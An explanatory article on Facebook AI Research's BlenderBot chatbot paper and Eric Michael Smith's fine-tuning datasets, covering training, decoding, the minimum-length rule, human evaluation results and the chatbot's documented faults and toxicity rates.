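# Eric Michael Smith and BlenderBot 1: "Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot"

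## What BlenderBot was and what Smith contributed

BlenderBot is a family of English-language chatbots that Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, released as open-source software on 29 April 2020. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes how its twelve authors, including Eric Michael Smith, built and tested the chatbots at Facebook AI Research, the company's artificial intelligence laboratory.

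An open-domain chatbot is a program meant to hold a conversation on any subject. A closed-domain chatbot responds to keywords or recognised intentions and carries out a fixed task, such as booking a flight. In early 2020 open-domain chatbots still had weaknesses that kept them from general use. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) observed in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that these chatbots often gave replies that made no sense in context or were so vague that they would fit almost any context.

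### Basic concepts

BlenderBot is a neural network that processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The size of such a network is usually measured by how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has. Roller and colleagues released versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters.

The researchers trained each version in two stages. The first, pre-training, used about 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit. For each comment, the network received the thread leading up to it and had to predict the comment token by token. The researchers filtered out comments by known bots, comments containing links and comments shorter than five characters, among others. The remaining comments were still noisy and came from group discussions, whereas a chatbot talks with one person. So in the second stage, fine-tuning, they trained the network further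 on four much smaller collections of two-person conversations, each chosen to encourage certain conversational habits.

In both stages, training raised the probability that the model assigned to the real human reply. For a context $x$ and a reply made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it minimised

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct token, given the context and the earlier tokens of the reply. Perplexity puts this quantity on a more readable scale: divide the sum by $T$ and take the exponential. A model that assigned probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a reply would have a perplexity of 4 on it, as if it had been choosing evenly among four options each time. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Scores compare only between models with the same token dictionary, which rules out comparing the smallest BlenderBot (55,000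 entries) with the two larger ones (8,000).

A chatbot can either retrieve its replies or generate them. A retrieval model scores a large stock of existing replies, typically every reply in its training data, against the conversation so far and returns the best match. A generative model composes a new reply one token at a time. Retrieved replies were written by people and tend to be livelier, but the model can only return replies it already has. Generative models don't have this limit, but they were prone to dull and repetitive replies. The main BlenderBot models are generative, while the experiments in Smith's own dataset paper used retrieval.

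### Google's Meena

Three months before BlenderBot, on 28 January 2020, Google announced Meena, a generative chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Google trained it on 341 gigabytes of text filtered from public social-media conversations, according to Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) rated its quality by judging whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The score was the average of the two percentages. The second question was needed because a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" had 70% of its replies marked as sensible, but none as specific. Meena scored 79% in its full version and 72% without its reply filter and tuned decoding, compared with 86% for people.

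Adiwardana and colleagues also found that perplexity correlated strongly with these scores across different versions of Meena (R² = 0.93). They suggested that a human-level score might be within reach if researchers could lower perplexity further by improving the model's predictions.

Google did not release Meena, citing the challenges of safety and bias, so outsiders could examine only its published conversation logs. Facebook released BlenderBot's trained parameters and the code for fine-tuning and evaluating it. In its announcement, *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020), Facebook AI described BlenderBot as the largest open-domain chatbot to date, at 3.6 times the size of the largest existing system. That comparison holds for the 9.4-billion-parameter version. The 2.7-billion-parameter version is close to Meena in size and roughly follows its design, so comparing it with Meena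 is more informative.

Roller and colleagues accepted that scale and perplexity matter, but argued that the choice of fine-tuning data and decoding method also matters. Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's token probabilities into a reply. Smith's documented contribution concerns the fine-tuning data.

### The record of authorship

Smith is tenth of the twelve authors listed on *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*. Roller and colleagues did not state who did what, either in the April 2020 version or in the one published a year later in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2021). The published PDF names all twelve authors, but the paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, omits Kurt Shuster and so lists Smith ninth.

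The paper lists Smith's affiliation as Facebook AI Research. The profile *Eric Smith* on The Org, a third-party directory, lists an earlier post as a research engineer at the lab but gives no dates for it.

There is no record of how the work on BlenderBot was divided, so Smith can't be credited with a particular part of its code, tests or text. However, two of the four datasets used to fine-tune it came from papers that Smith co-wrote. The Anthology lists Smith as second author of one and first author of the other.

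### The datasets

The earlier dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, appeared at a conference in 2019. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) described it in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. They collected about 25,000 conversations in which one crowd worker described an emotional situation, such as getting a promotion, and another listened and responded to the first worker's feelings. Human judges found models that used this dataset more empathetic than models trained only on internet conversation.

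Two other collections covered different skills. ConvAI2 has about 140,000 utterances by pairs of workers getting to know each other. Each worker played an invented persona described in a few sentences, such as "I have a pet hamster". Wizard of Wikipedia has about 194,000 utterances from conversations that draw facts from Wikipedia and cover some 1,250 topics.

Each of the three datasets trains one skill, but a chatbot with all three skills may still fail to recognize when to offer sympathy and when to give a fact. In *Can You Put it All Together*, Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built BlendedSkillTalk to study that problem. The published version has asterisks beside Smith's and Mary Williamson's names. Asterisks often indicate equal contribution, but no footnote explains these, so it is safest to describe Smith as the "first-listed author".

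To collect the conversations, the researchers paired crowd workers and gave each a two-sentence persona from ConvAI2 that the partner could not see. They showed both workers two opening utterances, taken with equal probability from ConvAI2, Wizard of Wikipedia or EmpatheticDialogues, and asked them to continue the conversation. The workers also saw the topic if the opening came from Wizard of Wikipedia, or a description of the situation if it came from EmpatheticDialogues. The researchers told them to be knowledgeable, to be empathetic or to give personal details whenever appropriate.

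One worker in each pair, the "unguided" speaker, spoke first and wrote without help. The other, the "guided" speaker, saw three suggested replies at every turn, one from each of three models that the researchers had trained on the three older datasets. These were retrieval models, so the suggestions were sentences that people had written for those datasets. The guided speaker could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The researchers wanted to stop people from settling into a single kind of talk or falling back on generic remarks. Guided speakers used a suggestion in 20.5% of their utterances, most often one from the empathy model.

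A conversation about video games illustrates the procedure. The unguided speaker's persona designs video games for a living and has a son on the local football team. The guided speaker's persona has green eyes and wears cat-eye glasses. The opening, from Wizard of Wikipedia, is about video game design. The guided speaker first sends the knowledge model's suggestion unchanged, saying that some games are works of personal expression, although critics have disputed whether they are art. A few turns later, the unguided speaker mentions relaxing with games after a stressful day. The guided speaker takes the empathy model's suggestion about enjoying the same thing after work and rewrites it to mention a gaming session. They then discuss their sons' hobbies, football, and the guided speaker's glasses, which would break if the speaker tried to play.

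The blend can also be uneven. In the example, seven of the twelve utterances the workers wrote are labeled as personal background and only one as empathy, and that one is a polite question about whether the glasses are new or vintage. The labels were more balanced across more than 700 conversations that crowd workers annotated: 43.7% were personal background, 20.5% knowledge, 20.3% empathy and 15.4% personal situations. Over 70% of these conversations contained at least three of the four.

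Smith and colleagues discarded conversations with very short messages, heavy repetition or too many capitals. They also discarded those in which the guided speaker only copied suggestions, and those flagged by a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as offensive or acceptable. This left 6,808 conversations, 4,819 of them for training. Different workers produced the training and test conversations so that a model could not score well by learning individual habits.

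### The experiment on blending skills

Smith and colleagues then compared ways of giving one chatbot all three skills. They started from a retrieval model with 256 million parameters, pre-trained on Reddit comments, and varied the steps after pre-training.

A model fine-tuned on the three older datasets at once can learn to tell them apart by the context supplied with each conversation. ConvAI2 conversations come with personas, Wizard of Wikipedia conversations come with a topic, and EmpatheticDialogues conversations have neither. The model can therefore learn that a persona at the top means personal chat, without learning when personal chat is suitable. BlendedSkillTalk conversations always include personas, and on them the model took 64.4% of its replies from ConvAI2 and only 11.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia. The researchers then added a persona and a topic to every training conversation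 that lacked them, so that neither indicated which dataset a conversation came from. The ConvAI2 share fell to 38.9%, and the Wizard of Wikipedia share rose to 29.4%.

People do not divide their talk evenly, so an even split was not the goal. After the researchers fine-tuned the corrected model further on BlendedSkillTalk, 48.1% of its replies came from ConvAI2, 21.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia and 30.5% from EmpatheticDialogues. The human labels are close to this, at 43.7%, 20.5% and 35.7%, if empathy and personal situations are grouped together, as they are in EmpatheticDialogues.

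For the human evaluation, crowd workers had at least 100 conversations with each model and rated it from 1 to 5. The overall score measures how much they would like a long conversation with that model.

| How the chatbot got its skills | Knowledge | Empathy | Talk about itself | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 only | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia only | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
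| EmpatheticDialogues only | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| BlendedSkillTalk only | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Random choice among the three single-skill models | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Classifier choosing among the three single-skill models | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| All three older datasets together | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| All three together, then BlendedSkillTalk | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The best blended model scored 3.6, while the single-skill models scored 2.6 to 3.0. The margins of error are 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Variety alone does not explain it, because switching between skills at random scored only 2.7.

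These ratings support adding BlendedSkillTalk less strongly than they support combining the older datasets. Adding it raised the overall score from 3.4 to 3.6, which is no more than the margin. An automatic test supports it better. On BlendedSkillTalk's test conversations, the model ranked the real human reply first in 83.8% of cases after the data was added, up from 80.1%. But some gain was to be expected, because the test conversations were of the same kind as the added training data.

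All of these chatbots chose their replies from sentences that people had already written, so blending skills meant choosing from the right part of that collection. The larger BlenderBot models are more than ten times the size and compose their own sentences. Smith and colleagues had not shown that the same data would help a model of that kind.

Roller and colleagues still used it there and found that it raised the chatbot's ratings. They fine-tuned on ConvAI2, Wizard of Wikipedia, EmpatheticDialogues and BlendedSkillTalk together, a combination they called the BST tasks. They also adopted BlendedSkillTalk's format, giving the chatbot a two-sentence persona and, in a third of conversations, a topic. For the larger models, the fine-tuning commands on the project page for *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* give BlendedSkillTalk a weight of 1 and each of the other datasets a weight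 of 3, so the blended conversations were a small part of the mix.

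## Model size, fine-tuning and reply length: what improved the ratings

BlenderBot's generative models are Transformers, the kind of neural network used in most modern language models. Each has an encoder, which turns the conversation so far into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to write the reply.

### From message to reply

To reply to a user, the program joins the persona, sometimes a topic, and the conversation so far into a single sequence of tokens, called the context. The fine-tuning commands that Roller and colleagues published limit the context to 128 tokens in the two larger versions, so a long conversation does not fit. The decoder then gives every token in its dictionary a probability of coming first in the reply. The program picks one, and the decoder computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the program picks a special token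 that marks the end of the reply.

The simplest way to pick each token is greedy search, which always takes the most likely one. This can lead to a less likely sequence overall. If the decoder gives "I" a probability of 0.5 and "Yes" 0.4, but the best continuation of "I" has a probability of only 0.4 while a comma after "Yes" has 0.9, greedy search picks "I" and reaches a two-token sequence with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. "Yes," would have had 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial replies at once (ten in BlenderBot). At each step it extends all of them with every possible token, scores the results and keeps the best ones.

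The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, usually from a shortlist of likely tokens. Meena used a variant that samples 20 complete replies and returns the most probable one.

### Size and perplexity

The three versions differ in more than their number of parameters:

| Version | Encoder and decoder layers | Dictionary | Perplexity on Reddit comments |
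|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 8 and 8 | 55,000 tokens | 25.6 (not comparable) |
| 2.7 billion | 2 and 24 | 8,000 tokens | 13.3 |
| 9.4 billion | 4 and 32 | 8,000 tokens | 12.2 |

Roller and colleagues measured perplexity on comments they had held back from training. The training comments contained 56.8 billion tokens for the models to predict. Each of the larger models trained for about 200,000 steps of roughly 500,000 tokens, or nearly two passes through the data. The 2.7-billion-parameter model was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. The smallest model came from an earlier project, which trained it on a less filtered version of the Reddit data.

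Fine-tuning lowered perplexity more than increasing the model's size did. The April 2020 paper reported that fine-tuning cut the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average perplexity from 13.71 to 8.98 on held-back conversations from the four BST tasks. In the version published in 2021, Roller and colleagues corrected the first figure to 11.98, which still leaves a large gain. Without fine-tuning, moving from 2.7 to 9.4 billion parameters only lowered the average from 11.98 to 11.19. The comparison favours fine-tuning, though, because the test conversations came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning data.

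Perplexity also can't measure the effect of decoding, because it is calculated without the model generating a reply. Two chatbots with the same parameters but different decoding methods have identical perplexity, however different their replies are, so the researchers needed people to compare them.

### The ACUTE-Eval test

Margaret Li, Jason Weston and Stephen Roller had introduced a suitable test in *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019). Weston and Roller also worked on BlenderBot. In the test, a rater reads two complete conversations side by side and chooses the better of two marked speakers, one from each conversation. Comparing single replies is cheaper, but raters who see only one reply can't notice that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. When raters instead score whole conversations from 1 to 5, some are more generous than others.

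Roller and colleagues asked two of the questions from that work: "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" for engagingness, and "Which speaker sounds more human?" for humanness. These wordings had produced the most agreement between raters in trials of several phrasings.

Collecting conversations between people and chatbots takes time, so the researchers based most of their design choices on self-chat, in which a model talks to a copy of itself and people judge the transcript. Self-chat results usually match those from human conversations, but not for every system. For each self-chat comparison, the researchers collected about 140 judgments on the engagingness question.

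### The minimum-length rule

Beam search tends to produce replies shorter than the human ones in the training data. One reason is that a sequence's probability is a product of numbers below one, so it shrinks with every added token. To counter this, the researchers blocked the end token until the reply contained 20 tokens.

In the pets example, suppose the best partial reply is "Yes, I have a dog." That is seven tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one, and the decoder may well give the end token the highest probability next. The rule makes the program ignore the end token and continue, perhaps with "He is two years old. Do you have any pets yourself?" The reply now has 20 tokens and may end. The user gets an extra detail and a question to answer, without any change to the model's parameters.

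Raters strongly preferred longer replies. In self-chat with the 2.7-billion-parameter model, they preferred a 20-token minimum to no minimum by 83% to 17%. Also compared with no minimum, a minimum of 10 won by 68% to 32%, and a minimum of 40 did no better than 20, winning by 82% to 18%. A minimum of 5 made no significant difference. The researchers also tried a classifier that predicted a suitable length for each reply, which won by up to 81% to 19%. They kept the fixed minimum because it was simpler and did as well.

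In conversations with people, the chatbot's replies averaged 21.3 tokens with the minimum-length rule and 9.5 without it, so under the rule it usually stopped almost as soon as it could. People talking to each other averaged 18.0. The chatbot's human partners also wrote longer messages when it did, averaging 16.3 tokens instead of 11.3. Roller and colleagues took this as a possible sign of engagement, since typing takes effort, although people may just match the length of the messages they receive.

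Other decoding choices mattered less. Blocking any three-token sequence that had already occurred in the reply or the conversation beat no blocking by 59% to 41%, but the difference was not significant. Beam search with ten partial replies and the 20-token minimum tied with ordinary sampling at 50% and lost to Meena's method by 48% to 52%, which was also not significant. Earlier researchers had found beam search worse than sampling, and these results suggest that its short replies may have been part of the reason.

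The minimum-length rule also reversed a comparison between the generative model and retrieval, the method used in Smith's experiments on blending skills. A retrieval model beat the 90-million-parameter generative model by 67% to 33% in self-chat without a minimum length, but the generative model won by 71% to 29% in conversations with people once the minimum was applied.

### Results against Meena and against people

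For the final tests, crowd workers held 100 conversations with each model. Each conversation began with "Hi!" and lasted at least 14 turns, counting both speakers' messages. Raters compared these conversations with Google's published logs of Meena and with logs of Google employees talking to each other. The table shows the percentage of judgments that favoured each model, using the 2021 figures. By then, Roller and colleagues had added DialoGPT, an openly available 345-million-parameter chatbot trained on Reddit discussions.

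| Model | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| BlenderBot, 9.4 billion | 67% | 66% | 45% |
| BlenderBot, 90 million | 61% | 59% | 42% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion, no minimum length | 50% | 46% | 21% |
| 2.7 billion, Reddit pre-training only | 50% | 54% | 44% |
| DialoGPT, 20-token minimum | 45% | 47% | 34% |
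| DialoGPT, no minimum length | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| Meena | – | – | 28% |

The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot beat Meena significantly on both engagingness and humanness. Facebook AI's announcement gave the humanness result as 67%, but the paper gave 65%. Without the length rule, the same model only tied with Meena on engagingness, and its score against people fell from 49% to 21%. DialoGPT also gained from the rule, so the effect is not unique to BlenderBot.

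Reply length complicates the comparison with Meena, whose replies averaged 10.4 tokens. When BlenderBot's replies were about that short, raters had no preference between the two. The 75% result is therefore weak evidence that BlenderBot's underlying network was better, because it compares two complete systems, including their length settings. A fairer test would have given Meena a minimum reply length as well, but outsiders had no access to the model.

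The evidence that fine-tuning helps became weaker between the two versions of the paper. In April 2020, the model with only Reddit pre-training scored 53% against Meena and 36% against people. Facebook AI cited the 36% figure in its announcement to show the importance of blending skills. The 2021 figures are 50% and 44%, and the 44% is not significantly below 50%. Fine-tuning still raised the engagingness score against Meena from 50% to 75%, and the fine-tuned model won the self-chat comparison by a significant 60% to 40%, but the gain against people was only five points.

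Roller and colleagues did not state whether the Reddit-only model followed the length rule. Smith and others later tested the same model with what they described as the 2021 paper's generation settings, which suggests that it did. If so, the rule raised the score against people more than fine-tuning did, since the Reddit-only model reached 44% with the rule and the fine-tuned model reached 21% without it.

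**Size.** The 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the 90-million-parameter one by 57% to 43% in self-chat. With 140 judgments, 57% is about 80 votes. If raters had no preference, the expected number would be 70, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{140 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 5.9.$$

A result at least 10 votes from 70, in either direction, would then occur by chance about 11% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, which here requires at least 83 votes, or 59%. The result doesn't show that size is unimportant either, because a test this small would reach significance only about one time in three if the true preference were 57%.

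The larger model also did better in all three columns of the table, so some advantage is likely. There is no sign of a further advantage beyond 2.7 billion parameters. The 9.4-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity but lost the direct comparison on engagingness by 56% to 44%, a margin that would not be significant with 140 judgments. Roller and colleagues accepted Google's finding that perplexity correlates with human ratings when models share a decoding method, but their own largest model did not follow this pattern. The length rule also changed the ratings without changing perplexity.

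### What the conversations left out

Google had published only about 100 Meena conversations and had removed some toxic ones, which may have made Meena look better. Meena's human partners were employees who knew which chatbot they were talking to, and some greeted it by name, while BlenderBot's partners were paid strangers. Facebook's researchers discarded conversations in which a safety classifier flagged the human's messages, but they did not filter the chatbot's replies.

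"Open-domain" conversations also turned out not to be very open. For *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (Doğruöz and Skantze, 2021), two annotators classified the first 50 Meena conversations and the first 50 human ones from Google's logs. Both annotators labelled 44 of the Meena conversations and 49 of the human ones as mainly small talk. Since people also made small talk with each other, the likely cause is the set-up, which gives strangers no purpose or topic for their conversation.

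Doğruöz and Skantze then ran a small pilot with the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. One tester tried 16 kinds of conversation, including breaking bad news, making plans and asking a favour, first with the chatbot and then with a person. Five judges compared each pair of transcripts on a scale from −3 (definitely the chatbot) to 3 (definitely the human). Asked whom they would prefer for a long conversation, they gave a median score of 2 or 3 for every kind except persuasion, where it was 0. The judges generally preferred the person even though BlenderBot's replies were longer, averaging 16.4 words against the person's 11.6.

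The judges also preferred the human in small talk, where BlenderBot had almost matched humans in the earlier tests. The pilot had one tester, one human partner and one pair of transcripts per category, which is too little to estimate the gap reliably. But it shows how much the 49% result could depend on the kind of conversation tested.

BlenderBot's score against humans also depended on which humans it was compared with. When Roller and colleagues replaced the Google employees' conversations with those of crowd workers from BlendedSkillTalk, the score rose from 49% to 56%, although neither result differs significantly from 50%. Employees beat crowd workers by 56% to 44%. The researchers suggested that colleagues have more to say to each other than strangers do. Facebook AI limited its claim of near-human performance to this type of evaluation and acknowledged that the chatbot still had many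 weaknesses relative to people.

To test whether longer conversations would expose more of those weaknesses, the researchers collected 100 conversations of 28 turns and compared the second halves with the ordinary 14-turn conversations. They found no significant difference. They concluded that the conversations needed to be even longer, or that raters had to judge all 28 turns together, which would be hard for someone who had not taken part.

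### Smith's study of evaluation methods

Smith returned to this problem in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), which used BlenderBot to test five kinds of human evaluation. The paper used each kind to compare the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three alternatives: the same model without the length rule, the 90-million-parameter version, and the Reddit-only model.

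In two of the methods, crowd workers rated one chatbot at a time, either after every reply or with a score from 1 to 5 at the end. In a third, they saw two replies at every turn, one from each model, and the conversation continued with the one they chose. The other two were ACUTE-Eval with human conversations and with self-chat. The table shows BlenderBot's win rate on preference. For the single-chatbot methods, the researchers calculated win rates by repeatedly drawing ratings of the two models and comparing them.

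| Method | Against no minimum length | Against 90 million | Against Reddit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between replies while chatting | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| ACUTE-Eval, human conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| ACUTE-Eval, self-chat | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rating one chatbot after each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating one chatbot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

For the two methods that judge individual replies, the figures are the share of conversations a model wins, excluding the opening turns. This makes differences look larger. If every turn were counted separately from the start, the first row would be 63%, 48% and 80%.

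What improved BlenderBot most depends on the evaluation method. The length rule mattered more than fine-tuning under ACUTE-Eval, but less when people chose between replies while chatting. Smith and colleagues suggested that replies from the Reddit-only model often made little sense in context, which is easier to notice while chatting than when reading a finished transcript.

The length rule, by contrast, had a large advantage when raters saw both models' replies and a small one when they saw only one model's. Smith and colleagues proposed that a difference in length is conspicuous when the texts are side by side. A chatbot user sees only one model's replies, so the 83% to 17% result probably overstates how much the rule improves the user's experience. Even without a side-by-side comparison, raters marked 44% of individual replies as interesting with the rule and 35% without it.

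The workers' written reasons support both parts of this account. Those who chose the longer replies often used words such as "detailed", while those who chose the shorter ones used "simple", "short" and "direct". The researchers found no method that worked best in all three comparisons, and cautioned that three pairs of models were too few to establish a general rule.

### Longer answers in later research

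People still tended to prefer longer answers in later chatbots. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 language models in late 2023. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. When both answers came from the same model, the increase was 1.8 points. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

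Other recent evidence suggests that length has a smaller effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and that the two groups could not be told apart by length alone.

A link between length and higher ratings need not be a bias, since longer answers may contain more useful content. In the original pairs of texts in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the text designed to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time. To separate length from quality, the researchers produced new versions in which the weaker text was longer and asked the same people to judge again. They warned that even this could not isolate a bias towards length, because rewriting a text to a new length may also change its quality. BlenderBot's length rule raises the same difficulty, since it adds content as well as words.

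On tasks with checkable results, longer replies can accompany worse performance. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated conversations in which language models received instructions piece by piece. On five of six tasks, performance fell as the models' replies grew longer. The researchers attributed this to longer replies containing more assumptions, which cause confusion in later turns.

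## The failures and safety warnings stated at release

Roller and colleagues did not take BlenderBot's 49% score against people as a sign that open-domain conversation was nearly solved. Their paper describes the faults of the 2.7-billion-parameter version at length, with examples from its conversations with crowd workers and from conversations in which the researchers probed for weaknesses.

### Faults in conversation

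The chatbot overused a few stock phrases. In 100 conversations with crowd workers, it used "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages. It also used "lot of fun" 39 times and "have any hobbies" 34 times, which the people never used. Roller and colleagues linked this to beam search, which favours probable replies and so produces common wording even more often than people do. The minimum-length rule made replies more detailed, but the chatbot still overused stock phrases.

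Raters had little chance of noticing repetition across conversations, because they judged each one separately. "Do you have" came up about once per conversation on average, which is unremarkable in a single conversation. The rule against repeating three-token sequences doesn't prevent this, since it only applies within a conversation. The researchers expected that someone who talked to BlenderBot for days or weeks would find it repetitive and dull.

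BlenderBot also tended to copy what users said about themselves. If a user mentioned having a dog, it would often reply that it had a dog too and loved walking it, and it claimed to like the same bands as the user. The researchers saw this even in the conversations they had picked out as successes, and in Meena's logs. Agreement can make a chatbot pleasant to talk to, so raters asked about engagingness are unlikely to penalise it. The researchers suggested also asking raters whether the chatbot kept to its persona. But raters can rarely tell from a two-sentence persona whether the speaker has a dog, and a persona that answered every such question would have to be much longer.

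Contradictions were less common, especially in the larger models. In one conversation with a crowd worker, the chatbot contradicted itself by making statements that could all be true only if Georgia were in the Midwest. Roller and colleagues reasoned that ordinary text rarely contradicts itself, so a model trained to imitate it usually avoids contradictions unless a user writes something unusual.

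The chatbot sometimes asked for information it already had. For example, it might ask what pets a user has after the user has mentioned a dog. If the user's message was still in the context, the researchers considered this a failure to infer that the question was already answered, not true forgetting.

In longer conversations, the message may actually have been gone from the context, which held only 128 tokens. With the length rule, a message and its reply took about 38 tokens on average, so the context had room for little more than three exchanges, even without a persona. By the end of a 14-turn conversation, which has seven exchanges, roughly the first half was no longer in the context. The model also kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Other researchers had already built Transformers with longer contexts, but Roller and colleagues had not tried them and doubted that their short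 test conversations would show the benefit.

The chatbot also invented facts, a fault known as hallucination. It described Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, as an Italian footballer, and Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer. It wrongly told a crowd worker that the survival games *The Long Dark* and *The Forest* had the same makers. The standard model can't look anything up, so its facts come only from patterns stored in its parameters.

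The researchers could easily provoke factual errors, but these were rare in the crowd workers' conversations. Those conversations mostly covered the basics of getting to know someone and seldom lasted long enough to go deeper. BlenderBot also changed the subject often, perhaps because of its ConvAI2 training data, which kept it away from questions it would have got wrong. Giving the speakers a topic to discuss in depth, as Wizard of Wikipedia does, would have been a harder test.

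Roller and colleagues used two puns to test whether BlenderBot understood the facts it did have, and they printed both conversations in full in the 2021 version of the paper. In the first, a researcher joked that horses go to "Hayvard". BlenderBot could describe horses and Harvard but could not connect them, and it said that Hayvard was in Cambridge. After the researcher explained that this was a bad pun, BlenderBot replied that it had learned something new. When the researcher asked what it had learned, it said that Boston University is in the Boston area.

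The second joke was about a mushroom who goes to a party because he is a "fun guy", which sounds like "fungi". After an explanation, BlenderBot replied that it now got the joke, and described it as a play on "fungus", which it said is also pronounced "fun guy". Roller and colleagues judged that it was only pretending to understand. The Hayvard conversation shows more clearly that the model could have the facts without connecting them, because in the mushroom example the answer was nearly right and the researcher had just supplied most of it. Further explanation could not have taught the model the connection permanently, because a conversation does not change its parameters.

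### Two attempted repairs

To reduce stock phrases, the researchers tried unlikelihood training, a method from earlier work. It keeps the ordinary training goal but also penalises the model for giving a high probability to tokens that it overuses. If $C_t$ is the set of tokens to discourage at position $t$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

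Training then minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight, set to 0.25. A discouraged token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the penalty before weighting, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. To choose the tokens, the researchers kept a running count of the phrases the model generated during training and discouraged those it used more often than people did.

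The table shows how often five of the phrases appeared in conversations with crowd workers.

| Phrase | Ordinary training | Unlikelihood training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have | 110 | 60 | 6 |
| What do you | 57 | 20 | 6 |
| I like to | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| have any hobbies | 34 | 22 | 0 |
| That sounds like | 36 | 37 | 0 |

Most of the phrases became less common, but "Do you have" was still ten times as frequent as in human conversation, and "That sounds like" did not decline. The researchers counted only the phrases that the ordinary model used most, so they would have missed any others that the new model had begun to overuse.

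Engagingness did not improve. The new model won the self-chat comparison by 54% to 46%, which was not significant. It scored 64% against Meena and 48% against people, while the ordinary model scored 75% and 49%. It did better on humanness, scoring 70% against Meena compared with the ordinary model's 65%. Roller and colleagues argued that short conversations judged separately could not show the benefit of less repetition. That is plausible for a phrase that comes up about once per conversation, but their test of 28-turn conversations included only the ordinary model, so it could not confirm their explanation.

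The other repair gave the model access to Wikipedia. At each turn, a classifier determined whether the reply needed outside knowledge. If so, a keyword search found candidate passages, and a retrieval model picked one sentence from them. The generative model then wrote its reply with that sentence added to the context. The training examples came from Wizard of Wikipedia, which records the sentence the human speaker relied on.

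With retrieval, the chatbot correctly identified both Zaremba and Tobin. Its ratings still fell, from 75% to 61% against Meena on engagingness and from 49% to 47% against people. The researchers suggested that this was because the test conversations rarely called for deeper knowledge and because the model sometimes used knowledge unnecessarily or incorrectly. The ratings can't show how much of the drop was due to a weakness in the test and how much to a weakness in the chatbot.

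### Unsafe language

A model trained to imitate people also learns their offensive language. Roller and colleagues expected fine-tuning to reduce this, because the crowd workers who wrote the BST conversations had instructions to avoid toxic language. To check, they had the 90-million-parameter model, with and without fine-tuning, reply to contexts from held-out Reddit and ConvAI2 conversations. They then screened its replies and the original human replies with a list of banned words and with a safety classifier. The table shows the percentage flagged.

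| Source of the replies | Reddit, classifier | Reddit, word list | ConvAI2, classifier | ConvAI2, word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5% | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.32% |
| Reddit pre-training only | 17.8% | 4.4% | 12.1% | 0.10% |
| After fine-tuning | 9.5% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.05% |

On Reddit contexts, the classifier flagged the pre-trained model's replies about as often as people's. On the friendlier ConvAI2 contexts, it flagged the model's replies three times as often as people's, which suggests that the model still wrote like Reddit users when the conversation was polite. Fine-tuning roughly halved the model's rate on Reddit contexts and cut its rate on ConvAI2 contexts by almost 90%. The word list flagged far fewer of the model's replies than the classifier did, since a reply can be offensive without containing any banned word.

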